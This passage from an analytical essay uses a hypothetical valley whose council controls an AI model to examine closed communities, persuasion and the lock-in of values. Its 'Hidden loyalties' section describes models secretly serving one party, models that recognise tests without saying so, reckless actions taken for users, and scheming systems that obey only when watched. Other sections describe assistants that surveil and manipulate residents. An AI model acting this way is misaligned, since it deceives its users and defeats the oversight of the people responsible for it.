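Operators can't be sure that a model will do what they want. In July 2025, two months after the first incident, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after another change to its instructions. xAI then removed that change. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

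Less dramatic failures are common. In the basic income experiment, the assistant was supposed to argue equally for either side, but it raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations with people it was meant to persuade to support the policy and only 1.8 with people it was meant to persuade to oppose it. When arguing against basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. The Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study answered many questions that a censor would have wanted them to refuse. Those in Liu's study refused some criticism even though they could correctly recognise that it organised nobody and was, in that sense, harmless to public order.

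Training can instil values more deeply than a prompt, but some methods work better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested several on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training it on documents that explained its intended values also helped. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

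Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more cautious, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because explaining values to a model may work better than drilling it on examples and still fail in many situations that nobody thought of.

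If the council trained its assistant on a hundred unflattering answers about the city, the assistant might repeat them perfectly and still praise the city's hospitals when Ruth asked about her son's asthma. The council could probably tolerate that, because it only needs the assistant to be unflattering on average, and one kind remark about hospitals wouldn't undo the effect of years of news about layoffs. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for an operator with something to hide, because a single answer could reveal it.

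### Hidden loyalties and a system's own aims

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to serve one party secretly while it appears to serve its users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes hidden loyalties as one of three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. The others are AI workforces openly loyal to an institution's leaders, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The work concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, according to Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*.

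A hidden loyalty in Ruth's assistant could be much more modest. The company that trained the model might want people to distrust politicians who favour regulating it. The assistant would follow the council's instructions on everything else, and the council could read its whole system prompt without finding anything wrong.

Ordinary tests could miss the loyalty if the model acted on it only in rare circumstances, as they missed the small Llama model's harmful answers to 2% of simulated users. If DeepSeek's restrictions can pass to models that learn from its answers, a loyalty might also pass to a successor that way. But a rare behaviour would be harder to transmit than censorship, which affects many answers.

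However, the model's hidden loyalty would have to go unnoticed by a great many people. Suppose one answer in 100,000 revealed it. If each of the valley's residents asked ten questions a day, together they would ask 14.6 million a year and get about 146 revealing answers. Someone would still have to recognise one of those answers as a sign of the loyalty, and most would probably look like ordinary mistakes. None of the documented cases described so far involves a hidden loyalty of this kind.

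The operator could also be an AI system pursuing its own aims. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, as very low. It also reports that the underlying model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware of overstepping. Misbehaving for a user is quite different from pursuing aims of its own. But the model often recognises when it is being tested and doesn't always mention it, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

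*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that, for a user, a scheming model is not very different from an obedient model that works for a scheming company. Ruth would see the difference when somebody tried to correct the system. A new council could rewrite the old one's prompt, but a system with aims of its own might follow the new prompt only when it expected someone to check. Better methods of instilling values would make such a system less likely, but they would also make the assistant obey the council more reliably, which could make a scheming council more dangerous.

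### Whether one system could take over

So far, no AI system has a monopoly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people worldwide, and Alphabet announced in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the figures can't be added together. They also include people who ask only one question a week, which makes them a poor measure of how many people get most of their information from a single assistant.

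Several forces could still push people towards one system:

- The cost of building a leading model keeps most newcomers out.
- People may not want to move their personal history to a rival that is only slightly better.
- Governments can choose for everybody, as El Salvador's did for its schools.
- Leading developers can refuse to help their rivals. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard that enforces this is now visible but still in place. If the best models speed up the development of the next ones, a company that keeps that help to itself could pull further ahead.

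However, the largest companies have enough money to keep competing, and a dissatisfied user can open another app in a minute. People can also download some models, and no company can withdraw a copy they already have. Rivals are a weaker check if their models make the same mistakes, but researchers disagree about how similar the models are.

China shows that competition between products doesn't guarantee independent answers. The government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and hundreds of domestic services have since registered, all under one regulator. They would amount to a single system if the regulator dictated their answers, but it doesn't control them that fully. Refusal rates in Pan and Xu's study ranged from 10% to 60%, so a question that one model refused had a fair chance of being answered by another, at least among the versions they tested.

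To run an enclave, the council needs to be the only supplier to four thousand people, not to the whole world. Competition elsewhere makes that easier, because the council can choose a model for its price and for how well it follows instructions. Downloadable models also help, because once the weights are on a computer in the valley, the company that made them can't correct the assistant or cut it off. Ruth can then use a rival only if she has a connection that the council doesn't control.

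## Whether a closed society could keep its members and its values

A council that fully controlled the assistant could still lose control of the valley if residents kept moving away, or if their children grew up and chose a different council. Every community that wants to preserve a way of life has this problem. The Amish, a Christian group who avoid much modern technology, have lasted three centuries in America without AI, while at least one newer religion has lost most of the first children born into it. The idea that AI might make closed communities much more durable is speculative, but parts of it can be tested against the record of real communities.

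### Homeschoolers in the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris made the argument in an essay called "Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000" (2025). He begins by assuming that the better-known dangers don't happen. AI systems don't seize power, no person or country comes to dominate the rest, people who lose their jobs get a share of the new wealth, and no government decides how far AI may help people protect their beliefs. He then relies on four premises:

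1. Outside culture becomes more frightening. AI can try out provocative ideas and entertainments much faster than human writers can. Once AI labour is cheap, it also becomes worth studying and manipulating everyone individually, as swindlers now do only with the very rich. Parents who want to shield their children from all this have a good reason.
2. Isolation becomes cheap. Today a congregation has to vet films, find textbooks and put up with novels that are often worse than secular ones, because it has few talented writers. An AI could write ten thousand gripping novels that share its values, teach calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and watch everything a child reads.
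3. Isolation stops costing people a living. Children from insular communities often lack the qualifications and contacts for good jobs, which doesn't matter if nobody needs a job.
4. People live for a very long time. Cultures change partly because old people die and younger ones, who have met other ideas, take over. That stops if the church elders of 2025 are still in charge in 3025.

Shlegeris imagines a pastor asking an AI how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. The AI answers that members will probably lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and it recommends filters, lessons and monitoring. Some members take the advice, and a thousand years later their co-op still meets to teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

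If everybody received an income without working, a strict community could become both easier to live in and easier to leave. A lack of qualifications makes its members poorer, but it also makes leaving harder, because they would have to earn a living outside. With such an income, Ruth could move to the city and pay the rent. Whether the money kept people in the valley or led them to leave might depend on a detail such as whether it went to her or to the council.

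Long lives have a similar complication. They stop one generation from replacing another, but they also give each person more time to have a change of heart. Suppose that 15% of members leave over forty years of adult life, and that the risk is the same every year. It would then be about 0.4% a year, and the share of members remaining after a thousand years would be

0.996^1000 ≈ 2%

Most people who leave a strict religion do so when young. If the risk of leaving fell almost to zero after thirty, long lives would preserve the community, as Shlegeris supposes. But nobody has evidence about what happens to a person's convictions over a thousand years.

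### Whether people would choose to question their beliefs

Many of Shlegeris's friends are more optimistic. They expect that people with good evidence and plenty of time to think would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, so the homeschoolers would eventually accept what geologists say about the age of rocks. Shlegeris replies that this describes his friends better than it describes most people. Someone who has built an identity on a belief will usually keep the belief and drop the principle of believing whatever a wiser version of themselves would believe. He thinks that if an AI told devout Christians that the evidence was against their faith, they would switch to one that agreed with them.

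One commenter objected that developers' rules would prevent this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require their models to be objective. Another thought OpenAI's rules allowed most of what the essay describes, because the community's leaders could write the system prompt, which the rules rank above a child's questions. That commenter didn't think this was obviously wrong, since it would be odd for a private company to decide which beliefs parents may pass on.

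A third reader accepted that believers could buy a model that shared their beliefs, but doubted that anyone could sell one that kept them from ever talking to an honest model. The reader expected that most people would eventually meet an honest AI that cared about them, out of curiosity or by accident, and that it would patiently change their minds. Shlegeris answered that a family would have trouble telling such a model from a dishonest one that wanted their savings, so they could reasonably want their own AI to monitor conversations with either. He also compared this to homeschooling, which America permits, and said that making every AI promote an approved way of reflecting would be illiberal.

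The valley's council could escape developers' rules by downloading and retraining a model, so the first reader's defence would also need laws. The honest AI would probably need more than one conversation, since the conversations that Costello and colleagues tested weakened conspiracy beliefs by only a fifth on average. That study's participants had agreed to take part, but a homeschooled teenager might end the conversation as soon as it became uncomfortable.

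### Rival advisers

In a sketch he labels speculative fiction, Ozzie Gooen (2025) imagined people in 2028 choosing among AI advisers with different worldviews. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement use one reasoning system, the far left uses another, and people in the middle use a third. The most accurate system, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, so it appeals mainly to hedge funds and a few academics. The MAGA system is very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

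People have their advisers bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its advantage shrinks. Short-term decisions become very good almost everywhere, while the less accurate systems get better at preserving their followers' wider beliefs. Some systems find that undecided people are easier to convert than committed ones, and systems start competing for the undecided. Eventually most people with money are bound to one adviser, and the advisers make deals with one another on their behalf.

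An enclave needs a single operator, but in Gooen's sketch an adviser's followers become almost as closed-minded in an open market. Competition makes things worse there, because an adviser survives by keeping its followers, and it can do that without being accurate. Cheng's experiments with flattery suggest that today's systems already face a weak version of this incentive. But many people now use more than one assistant, and Gooen's scenario requires them to stop. An adviser might turn its users against one disliked rival, but it would be harder to turn them against every other source they might try.

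### How the Amish keep their children

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish people live in North America, 32% more than in 2017, and that at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. Cory Anderson, a demographer then at Penn State, studied records of over 263,000 Amish people and found a similar share of children joining. He also found that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children and that only 154 outsiders had joined in seventy or eighty years.

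The group's growth depends on its birth rate as much as on its hold over its children. If 85% of 6.1 children stay, about 5.2 people replace each pair of parents, and each generation is roughly 2.6 times as large as the one before. The Amish would keep growing even if nearly two-thirds of their children left. If women in the valley had the American average of 1.5 children, as Anderson gives it, and the same 85% stayed, the next generation would be

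1.5 × 0.85 ÷ 2 ≈ 64%

as large as the last. After five generations, four thousand residents would have shrunk to about 420. (This ignores newcomers and early deaths.) Even if nobody ever left, there would be only about 950, so the council would need large families, recruits or very long lives as well as a persuasive assistant.

The Amish also offer a test of whether isolation keeps people in. In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) used a 1993 directory of one Ohio settlement to work out how many adult children had left.

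| Born | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Over much of this period, the settlement became less isolated. Farmers fell from 31% of household heads in 1973 to 17% in 1993, and many more men took jobs in factories and lumber yards, where some of their co-workers were not Amish. Families in which the father had such a job were no more likely than farming families to have a child leave. But an earlier study of the Amish in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, found that the children of non-farmers left much more often, so the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

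Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who see more of the outside world may be better able to judge it, and may decide they prefer their own. The growing contrast with modern America may also make Amish dress and customs a stronger mark of identity. Or the least committed families may have lost most of their children early on, so that later generations descended mainly from families who were good at keeping them. The figures are approximate, because the directory didn't always record what had become of someone, and a few of the youngest group may have left since.

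Evidence from Ohio suggests that a community can keep nearly all its children even while they work beside outsiders every day. This counts against the idea that easier isolation would be the decisive change, and even more against the hope that one conversation with an honest AI would free people.

Among Amish children, 85% join the church, but this doesn't show that they weighed up the doctrines and found them true. Those who decline to join see less of their families and get less help from them. The church excommunicates and shuns those who join and later leave, which can cut them off completely. Some people probably stay because they believe and others because they love their families, but the directory doesn't distinguish between them.

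The decision to leave also runs in families. At least one younger child left in 15% of families where the eldest stayed in the church, compared with 60% where the eldest left. Greksa and Korbin found that people were between 4 and 19 times as likely to leave if their next-older sibling had left. Something about these homes may have driven several children away, and a few families did lose most of their children. But a brother who has made a life outside can also explain how he did it and offer a spare room. That would give the valley's council a practical reason to have the assistant speak sadly of Ruth's sister, who is the person most likely to show Ruth that leaving is possible.

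### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s many parents in Britain and America feared that the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, had taken over their adult children's minds. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of pounds or dollars to kidnap their children and lock them up until they recanted. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls studying the church with independent funding, using a list of its British members and staying in its centres for long periods. She followed more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979.

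About 90% of the people who attended did not join. Most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, and by 1981 fewer than 4% of all who had attended were still members. According to Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), an American study of a 21-day programme run by the same church, 71% of people dropped out after the first two days and 9% joined. Those who joined had the same beliefs as the people who dropped out late and felt just as close to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it.

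These low rates show that most people could resist the church's methods. They may even overstate its power over the general public, since everyone in the studies had agreed to attend. Yet 4% is a large share of people to give up their careers for a new religion after one workshop. Some defenders of the idea of mind control point out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and those people then went back to their jobs.

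Barker's recruits also differ from people raised inside a group, because they had spent twenty years or more elsewhere and had friends and families they could go back to. An enclave's operator would be more interested in people like Ruth's son, who have known nothing else. But Barker reports that the Unification Church has also lost a large majority of the first cohort of children born into it. Unlike the Amish, it had fewer than 150 members in Britain when she studied it, so those children would have had few spouses, jobs or friends to choose from inside the movement.

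### The dispute over brainwashing

Whether anyone in such a group is "brainwashed" depends partly on which of two meanings the word has. Kent and Lindquist (2020) point out in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* that it can mean a psychological condition, in which someone has lost their individuality through coercion, or an organisation's programme of harsh punishment, forced confessions, isolation, hard labour and intense study. Such programmes exist, but sceptics mostly doubt that they produce the condition.

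Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science, defends the concept of brainwashing in Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025). The concept became famous in America during the Korean War, when captured airmen confessed to germ warfare and 21 prisoners chose to stay in China. In the 1970s a radical group kidnapped and abused the nineteen-year-old heiress Patricia Hearst. She later took part in one of its bank robberies, and said she had adapted her thoughts to match her captors'. Lemov thinks the process works through emotions, often old guilt or trauma, so intelligence is no protection. She sees something similar online, where a series of shocks disorients people and a feed or an AI companion then controls which messages they get.

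Cases of captivity are a poor guide to the effects of a friendly assistant. Prisoners have strong reasons to say they believe whatever their captors want, so an observer can't easily tell who has come to believe it. Lemov's claim that there is no protection against brainwashing is also hard to reconcile with the London workshops, where nine in ten people declined to join.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki made a more modest claim. *Methodological Fallacies in Anthony's Critique of Exit Cost Analysis* (Zablocki, 2005) treats brainwashing as an ordinary though extremely powerful kind of social influence, and presents the theory only as a way to find out whether it occurs in a given group. Zablocki was mainly interested in why people feel trapped in a group they are free to leave. Barker's figures don't refute this version, because most of the people she followed were never long-term members.

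Zablocki's critic Dick Anthony proposed testing whether groups that control a member's whole life lose fewer members than other groups, as they should if such control makes leaving harder. According to Anthony, Zablocki admitted that there was no evidence of this but considered it irrelevant. It seems relevant, because control that doesn't affect how many people leave does little to trap them. But a fair comparison would be hard to make, because a very controlling group may also drive more people away, and the two effects could cancel out.

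Kent and Lindquist think imprecise definitions and disagreement about free will have kept sociologists from making progress on brainwashing. The field is also polarised. Scholars on both sides have testified as experts in court, and some have worked with the religions they study. For an AI enclave, it would be more useful to measure how many members stay only because of the assistant, and what the other members would lose by leaving, than to decide whether either result counts as brainwashing.

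### What AI would change about leaving

Family is a large part of what makes leaving hard for people born into a new religion. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* describes interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with people who had left such groups. Many had put off leaving because it would mean breaking with their parents. They also felt they struggled more with finding jobs, dating and going to college. Most kept some religious faith.

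AI could make some parts of leaving a closed society easier. A person who had never rented a flat, opened a bank account or applied to a college could ask an ordinary chatbot how to do it, at any hour and without embarrassment. The chatbot could also teach them what their school had left out. This would be a great help to someone who leaves with an eighth-grade education and no friends outside, but only if the community doesn't control the chatbot.

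The valley's own assistant would make leaving harder in ways that few communities have managed before:

- Leaving takes planning, and the assistant would see most of it. If Ruth asked about bus times, moved her savings and wrote to her sister in the same week, the council could know before she had told anyone.
- Shunning currently depends on every relative refusing contact, and a soft-hearted aunt may give in. The council could simply have the assistant stop connecting calls from people who had left.
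- Ruth would also have to leave the assistant. It has years of her history, and people in Kirk's trial grew attached to an AI after only four weeks.

Whatever AI does, it can't easily replace a mother or a childhood friend. A community whose members stay for the sake of one another would still have a hold over them if somebody gave them all an honest assistant. It would lose much of that hold if a whole group of friends decided to go together, which is another reason for an operator to watch who talks to whom. (Whether a community may morally make leaving this difficult is a separate matter.)

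### How AI could fix values for generations

A community can keep its members and still lose its values. In 1993, Amish people were working in factories, which had once been grounds for excommunication. Each generation reads the same scripture but decides again how to apply it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that advanced AI could prevent such drift. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do the intellectual work that people do. They claim that it would become technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and build an institution that pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Applied to the valley, the method would go roughly like this:

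1. The council stores its values as digital data. This needn't be a short list of rules. It could be an entire AI system trained to understand what the founders wanted, or, if the technology ever existed, a working simulation of the founders' brains.
2. It keeps copies in several places and compares them regularly, replacing any copy that has changed.
3. It has AI systems do the work of officials, teachers and guards, so that the institution no longer depends on people who might lose their enthusiasm.
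4. When something unforeseen happens, it runs a stored original and asks what the values imply. If the AI systems doing the daily work have begun to answer differently, it replaces them with fresh copies.

Comparing copies is a powerful way to prevent accidental change. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in any year. A single copy would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century unaltered (0.99^100). With five copies and a majority vote every year, the values change only if at least three fail in the same year. The chance of that is

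10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000 a year. Over a thousand years the risk is about 1%, and a few more copies would make it negligible. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Five copies would be no help against someone who had permission to change them all, such as a newly elected council.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list AI among several technologies that could make values permanent. They note that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions exactly, and that AI could let a regime copy itself in the same way. Today, priests and judges settle arguments about what a text means, and they change over time. A stored AI system could keep giving the founders' interpretation.

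They also describe surveillance and lie detectors that find dissenters, and treaties that AI systems enforce even after both sides regret them. With advances in neuroscience, believers might alter their own minds, and perhaps their children's, so that they could never lose their faith. A world government would have no rival states, so its constitution might last for an extremely long time. A small enclave, by contrast, could lock in its values only for as long as the surrounding country let it.

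### Why closed regimes have fallen

Totalitarian states have tried hardest to control what people think, and so far they have not lasted long. *Stable totalitarianism* argues that all of them eventually fell to outside forces, internal resistance or gradual changes in values, though future technology could remove these causes. North Korea is hard to reconcile with the claim that all of them fell, since the Kim family has passed power down through three generations.

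The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or merely unlucky. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), he pointed out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war, while China relaxed under Deng Xiaoping after Mao died. He considered succession the key to a long-lasting regime. A ruler has to find successors who still believe, but as long as freer countries exist, outside influences will weaken their belief. A world government would not have this problem. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He worried that people might create one while trying to prevent some other catastrophe.

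80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1%, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither number is based on a count of similar cases, because there are none. They show only that people who have thought about the danger consider it small but not negligible.

An AI ruler, or a human ruler who lived a very long time, would avoid the problem of succession. Competition with freer neighbours might also matter less to an enclave than to a state. The Soviet Union had to keep up with American weapons and living standards, while the Amish have no such need and survive inside a far more powerful country that mostly leaves them alone.

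Hidden dissent could be more dangerous to the council. In "Now Out of Never" (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Under a repressive government, people conceal what they want, so nobody knows how many others agree. Each person will protest only if enough others already have.

A ten-resident version of his model shows how suddenly this can change. One resident will criticise the council whatever happens. Two will join in once two others have spoken. Six more need to hear from three, four, five, six, seven and eight people respectively, and the last resident will never speak. At first nobody joins the critic, so the valley looks content. Then a bad winter leaves one of the residents who needed two speakers willing to join after just one. She joins the critic, and with two people now speaking,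 the other resident who needed two joins as well. Each new speaker then brings in the next, until nine of the ten are complaining. Only one person's willingness to speak had changed, and a survey the week before would have found hardly anything unusual.

An assistant that people confide in could warn the council about that woman before she spoke. But if residents suspected it of reporting them, they would hide their doubts from it too, and the council would know no more than the East German government did. Kuran's mechanism also depends on people having private dissent to reveal, and they would have none if the assistant had convinced them all. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect faded within months, so an operator would probably end up with some residents who believed and others who had learned to keep quiet.

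Rulers can also quarrel with one another. When Amish leaders or congregations disagree, one side often moves away and founds a new settlement, and Elizabethtown College lists resolving such conflicts among the reasons for starting one. Greksa and Korbin cite a small Illinois settlement that had seen a great deal of factional conflict, where 51% of adult children left the church, though that figure comes from only 36 families. In the valley, a breakaway faction could take a copy of the assistant and change the system prompt, and residents would then have two systems that gave conflicting answers. To prevent this, the council would have to deny its own members access to the weights.

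Fixed values also make it harder to respond to shocks. A community that had stored its founders' views on medicine might face a disease the founders had never heard of. Assistants with strong influence slowed adaptation in Tomašev's simulations even though they learned from their users, and one that couldn't learn would presumably slow it more. Some communities would choose to suffer rather than change, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody to preserve the values.

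The stored values could be wrong from the start, and majority voting among copies would preserve the error along with everything else. If the council trained its assistant to "keep families together", the assistant might conclude that it should hide a violent husband's record from his wife. A person who saw this would probably realise that the founders hadn't meant it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would store a mind that could interpret the values instead of a slogan, but this works only if that mind understands them. Today's developers can't guarantee that it would, because alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and an institution that lasts a thousand years will meet many of them.

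### Which premises need more capable AI

The premises differ greatly in how much they ask of technology.

| Premise | What exists today | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside culture becomes frightening | Persuasive chatbots and feeds that shift some opinions | Manipulation of each person that works far better than in any experiment |
| Isolation is cheap | AI tutors, filters and AI-written books | Monitoring that catches nearly every outside influence |
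| Staying costs nobody a living | Some automation of paid work | AI that does most work, and a political decision to share the proceeds |
| Elders stay in charge for centuries | Ordinary medicine | A way to stop ageing |
| Stored values don't drift | Exact copies of a model's weights | Models that apply values reliably in situations nobody foresaw |
| Nobody can overthrow the order | Surveillance, and software that helps officials | Loyal automated police and armies, and no stronger neighbour |

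A premise that needs far more capable AI could still come true soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect slower progress where it depends on lengthy experiments, as in drug development, so long lives might come later than automated police. Sharing the proceeds of automation depends on politics, which AI may not speed up at all.

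The valley could have most of the tools to isolate its members cheaply this year. In about a decade, Ruth's nine-year-old son will reach the age at which Amish children choose whether to join the church. The council could give him an excellent tutor and a library of novels about the founders, but the Ohio records suggest it should pay more attention to whether his friends and cousins are staying.

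## Whether members' consent makes it acceptable

Daniel moved to the valley at forty, after a divorce. Before he came, the council showed him the assistant's instructions, including the one to favour good news about the settlement, and he spent a month in the city thinking it over. Five years later he has friends and sleeps well. He knows the council slants the news, and he says he would join again. Nobody has threatened him, and he could leave whenever snow isn't blocking the road.

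Daniel's life in the valley is harder to criticize than that of Ruth's son, who never agreed to anything. Daniel is neither forced nor unhappy, so a critic would need another reason to object to his life there.

### The case for leaving Daniel alone

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that nobody knows enough to design one best society for everyone. It proposes a framework in which people start, join or leave communities as they like, while a minimal state keeps the peace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, members of a community may give up rights there that the state would otherwise enforce. The framework is also a way to search for good communities, because those that serve people badly lose members and others copy the successful ones. The only people who can't pursue their utopia are those who want to force it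 on everyone else.

In a review of writing from the AI alignment community and related communities, Ramsahoye calls Nozick's framework the closest thing they have to a consensus about a desirable society after AGI.

The valley's council forces nobody to join, so Nozick's framework would permit the community. But his argument about searching depends on members noticing when a community serves them badly. In 1978 Nozick pointed out that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a socialist commune, and took this as a sign of how few people want socialism. A similar count would be much weaker evidence about the valley if the assistant could keep people satisfied whatever the place was like.

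*The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) relies on freedom of association instead. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) explains the metaphor, in which a liberal society is a sea and associations are islands. Each association sets its own rules and enforces them on members, who can leave if they object. Freedom of association lets people live by their beliefs, "whether these were freely chosen or not". So it would be no objection that the assistant had formed Daniel's beliefs, since parents and priests formed many other people's. This spares officials from having to judge whose beliefs are authentic, but it makes it very important that people can really leave.

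### The experience machine

Nozick also gave the best-known argument that contentment is not enough. He imagined a machine that could supply any experience a person wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In the 1974 version, people plug in for two years at a time, and in a 1989 version, they plug in for life and forget doing so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants refused to plug in in one study and 71% in another. If only feelings mattered to them, they should have accepted. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality is valuable in itself.

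Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people whether they would leave a simulated life, rather than enter one. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, you learn that because of a mix-up your whole life so far has been a computer program, and you are asked whether you want to be unplugged. Only 13% of participants chose reality when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. About half did when they would be a rich artist, or when the scenario didn't describe the life outside. De Brigard attributes much of this to status quo bias, a preference for things as they already are. If the same bias explains why people refuse to enter a simulation, their refusal is poor evidence that they value reality.

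A weakness of this explanation is that anyone who unplugs may lose everyone they know, so some of the people who stayed may have been loyal rather than biased. Dan Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking what a stranger who had already spent half a lifetime in the machine should do, and 55% chose the machine. That differs greatly from the original result, but a large minority still preferred reality.

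Status quo bias weakens the evidence on both sides of Daniel's case. An outsider may be disturbed by the valley simply because they are used to living elsewhere, and Daniel may say he would join again because he is used to life in the valley.

The valley also differs from the experience machine. The blog Hands and Cities points out that experience machines vary in whether other people are inside, how wrong the user is about the simulated world and the real one, and whether the user knows about the machine. Daniel's friends are real, and he is right about most of what happens around him. His mistakes mainly concern the city, and he has some idea of why he makes them.

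A closer comparison is Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life would go better if the love and respect were real, even if it felt the same. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral considerations distort this judgement, since an honest life may also do more good for others. The example suggests that truth counts for something, but it doesn't show how much, because the businessman would give up no happiness by having the real thing. Daniel gained friends and sleep but was left with a distorted picture of a city he had already decided to leave, and he may be better off overall.

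### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have, without deciding to and usually without noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might, and from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and still prefers the country has learned something, whereas a preference that reverses whenever the options change was probably an adaptation.

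Adaptation can make satisfaction misleading. Suppose a resident wants ten things and has six of them, or 60%. If she stops wanting three of the missing things, she has six out of seven, or about 86%, though she has gained nothing. An operator can raise satisfaction either by improving the valley or by reducing what people want. Reducing their wants may be easier, and an assistant could do it by never mentioning what the valley lacks. Ruth is happy with her choice of three pairs of boots, but she might be less happy if she saw thirty.

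Nearly everyone adapts, though, and often benefits. A man who at fifty stops longing to be a concert pianist isn't a victim. The origin of a preference doesn't show that it is bad for the person who has it. Daniel came to the valley partly to want less, which makes him more like Elster's monk than the fox. But he chose to lose only some of his wants, such as his taste for expensive restaurants. He didn't choose to lose interest in his old friends, if that has happened too.

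### What hidden influence does wrong

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence and illustrate it with two sets of friends. You love martinis but shouldn't drink. One set of friends parades martinis in front of you. The other secretly agrees to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide to stay sober. Only the second set manipulates you, although the articles are accurate and you are better off. You could take the first friends' pressure into account when deciding, but you didn't know the others were influencing you.

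On this view, manipulation is wrong because it stops people's choices from being their own, even if they would have chosen the same thing anyway. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. A member of an enclave could therefore be content and still have been wronged.

Whether the influence on Daniel is hidden depends on what he knows. Susser and colleagues say that smokers don't need to understand the psychology of a health warning, as long as they are roughly right about who put it there and why. Daniel has read the instructions, so by that standard the council isn't hiding its slant on the news from him. But if the assistant waits until he is tired to talk about the city, without his knowing that it does this, that influence is hidden.

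Other philosophers disagree that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that a guilt trip can be obvious, and defines manipulation as careless influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains his view, manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to the other person. If Klenk is right, publishing the assistant's instructions would not be enough to rule out manipulation.

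The same entry describes several challenges to the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that reasonable people may welcome some manipulation, for example in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On Gibert's view, Daniel would have little to complain about unless the council had violated such a right, for example by breaking a promise to him.

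One of the entry's examples counts against Gibert. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend probably did the right thing, but an honest way of stopping her would have been better. This suggests that there is a reason to avoid manipulation even when it helps someone and they would approve of the result.

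The wrong is harder to identify when nobody intends the influence. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it. An assistant that learned from users' ratings to keep Ruth from her sister might therefore not count as manipulating her, if no person planned it and the assistant has no intentions. Ruth would still lose as much as if someone had planned it.

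### When the system produces the verdict

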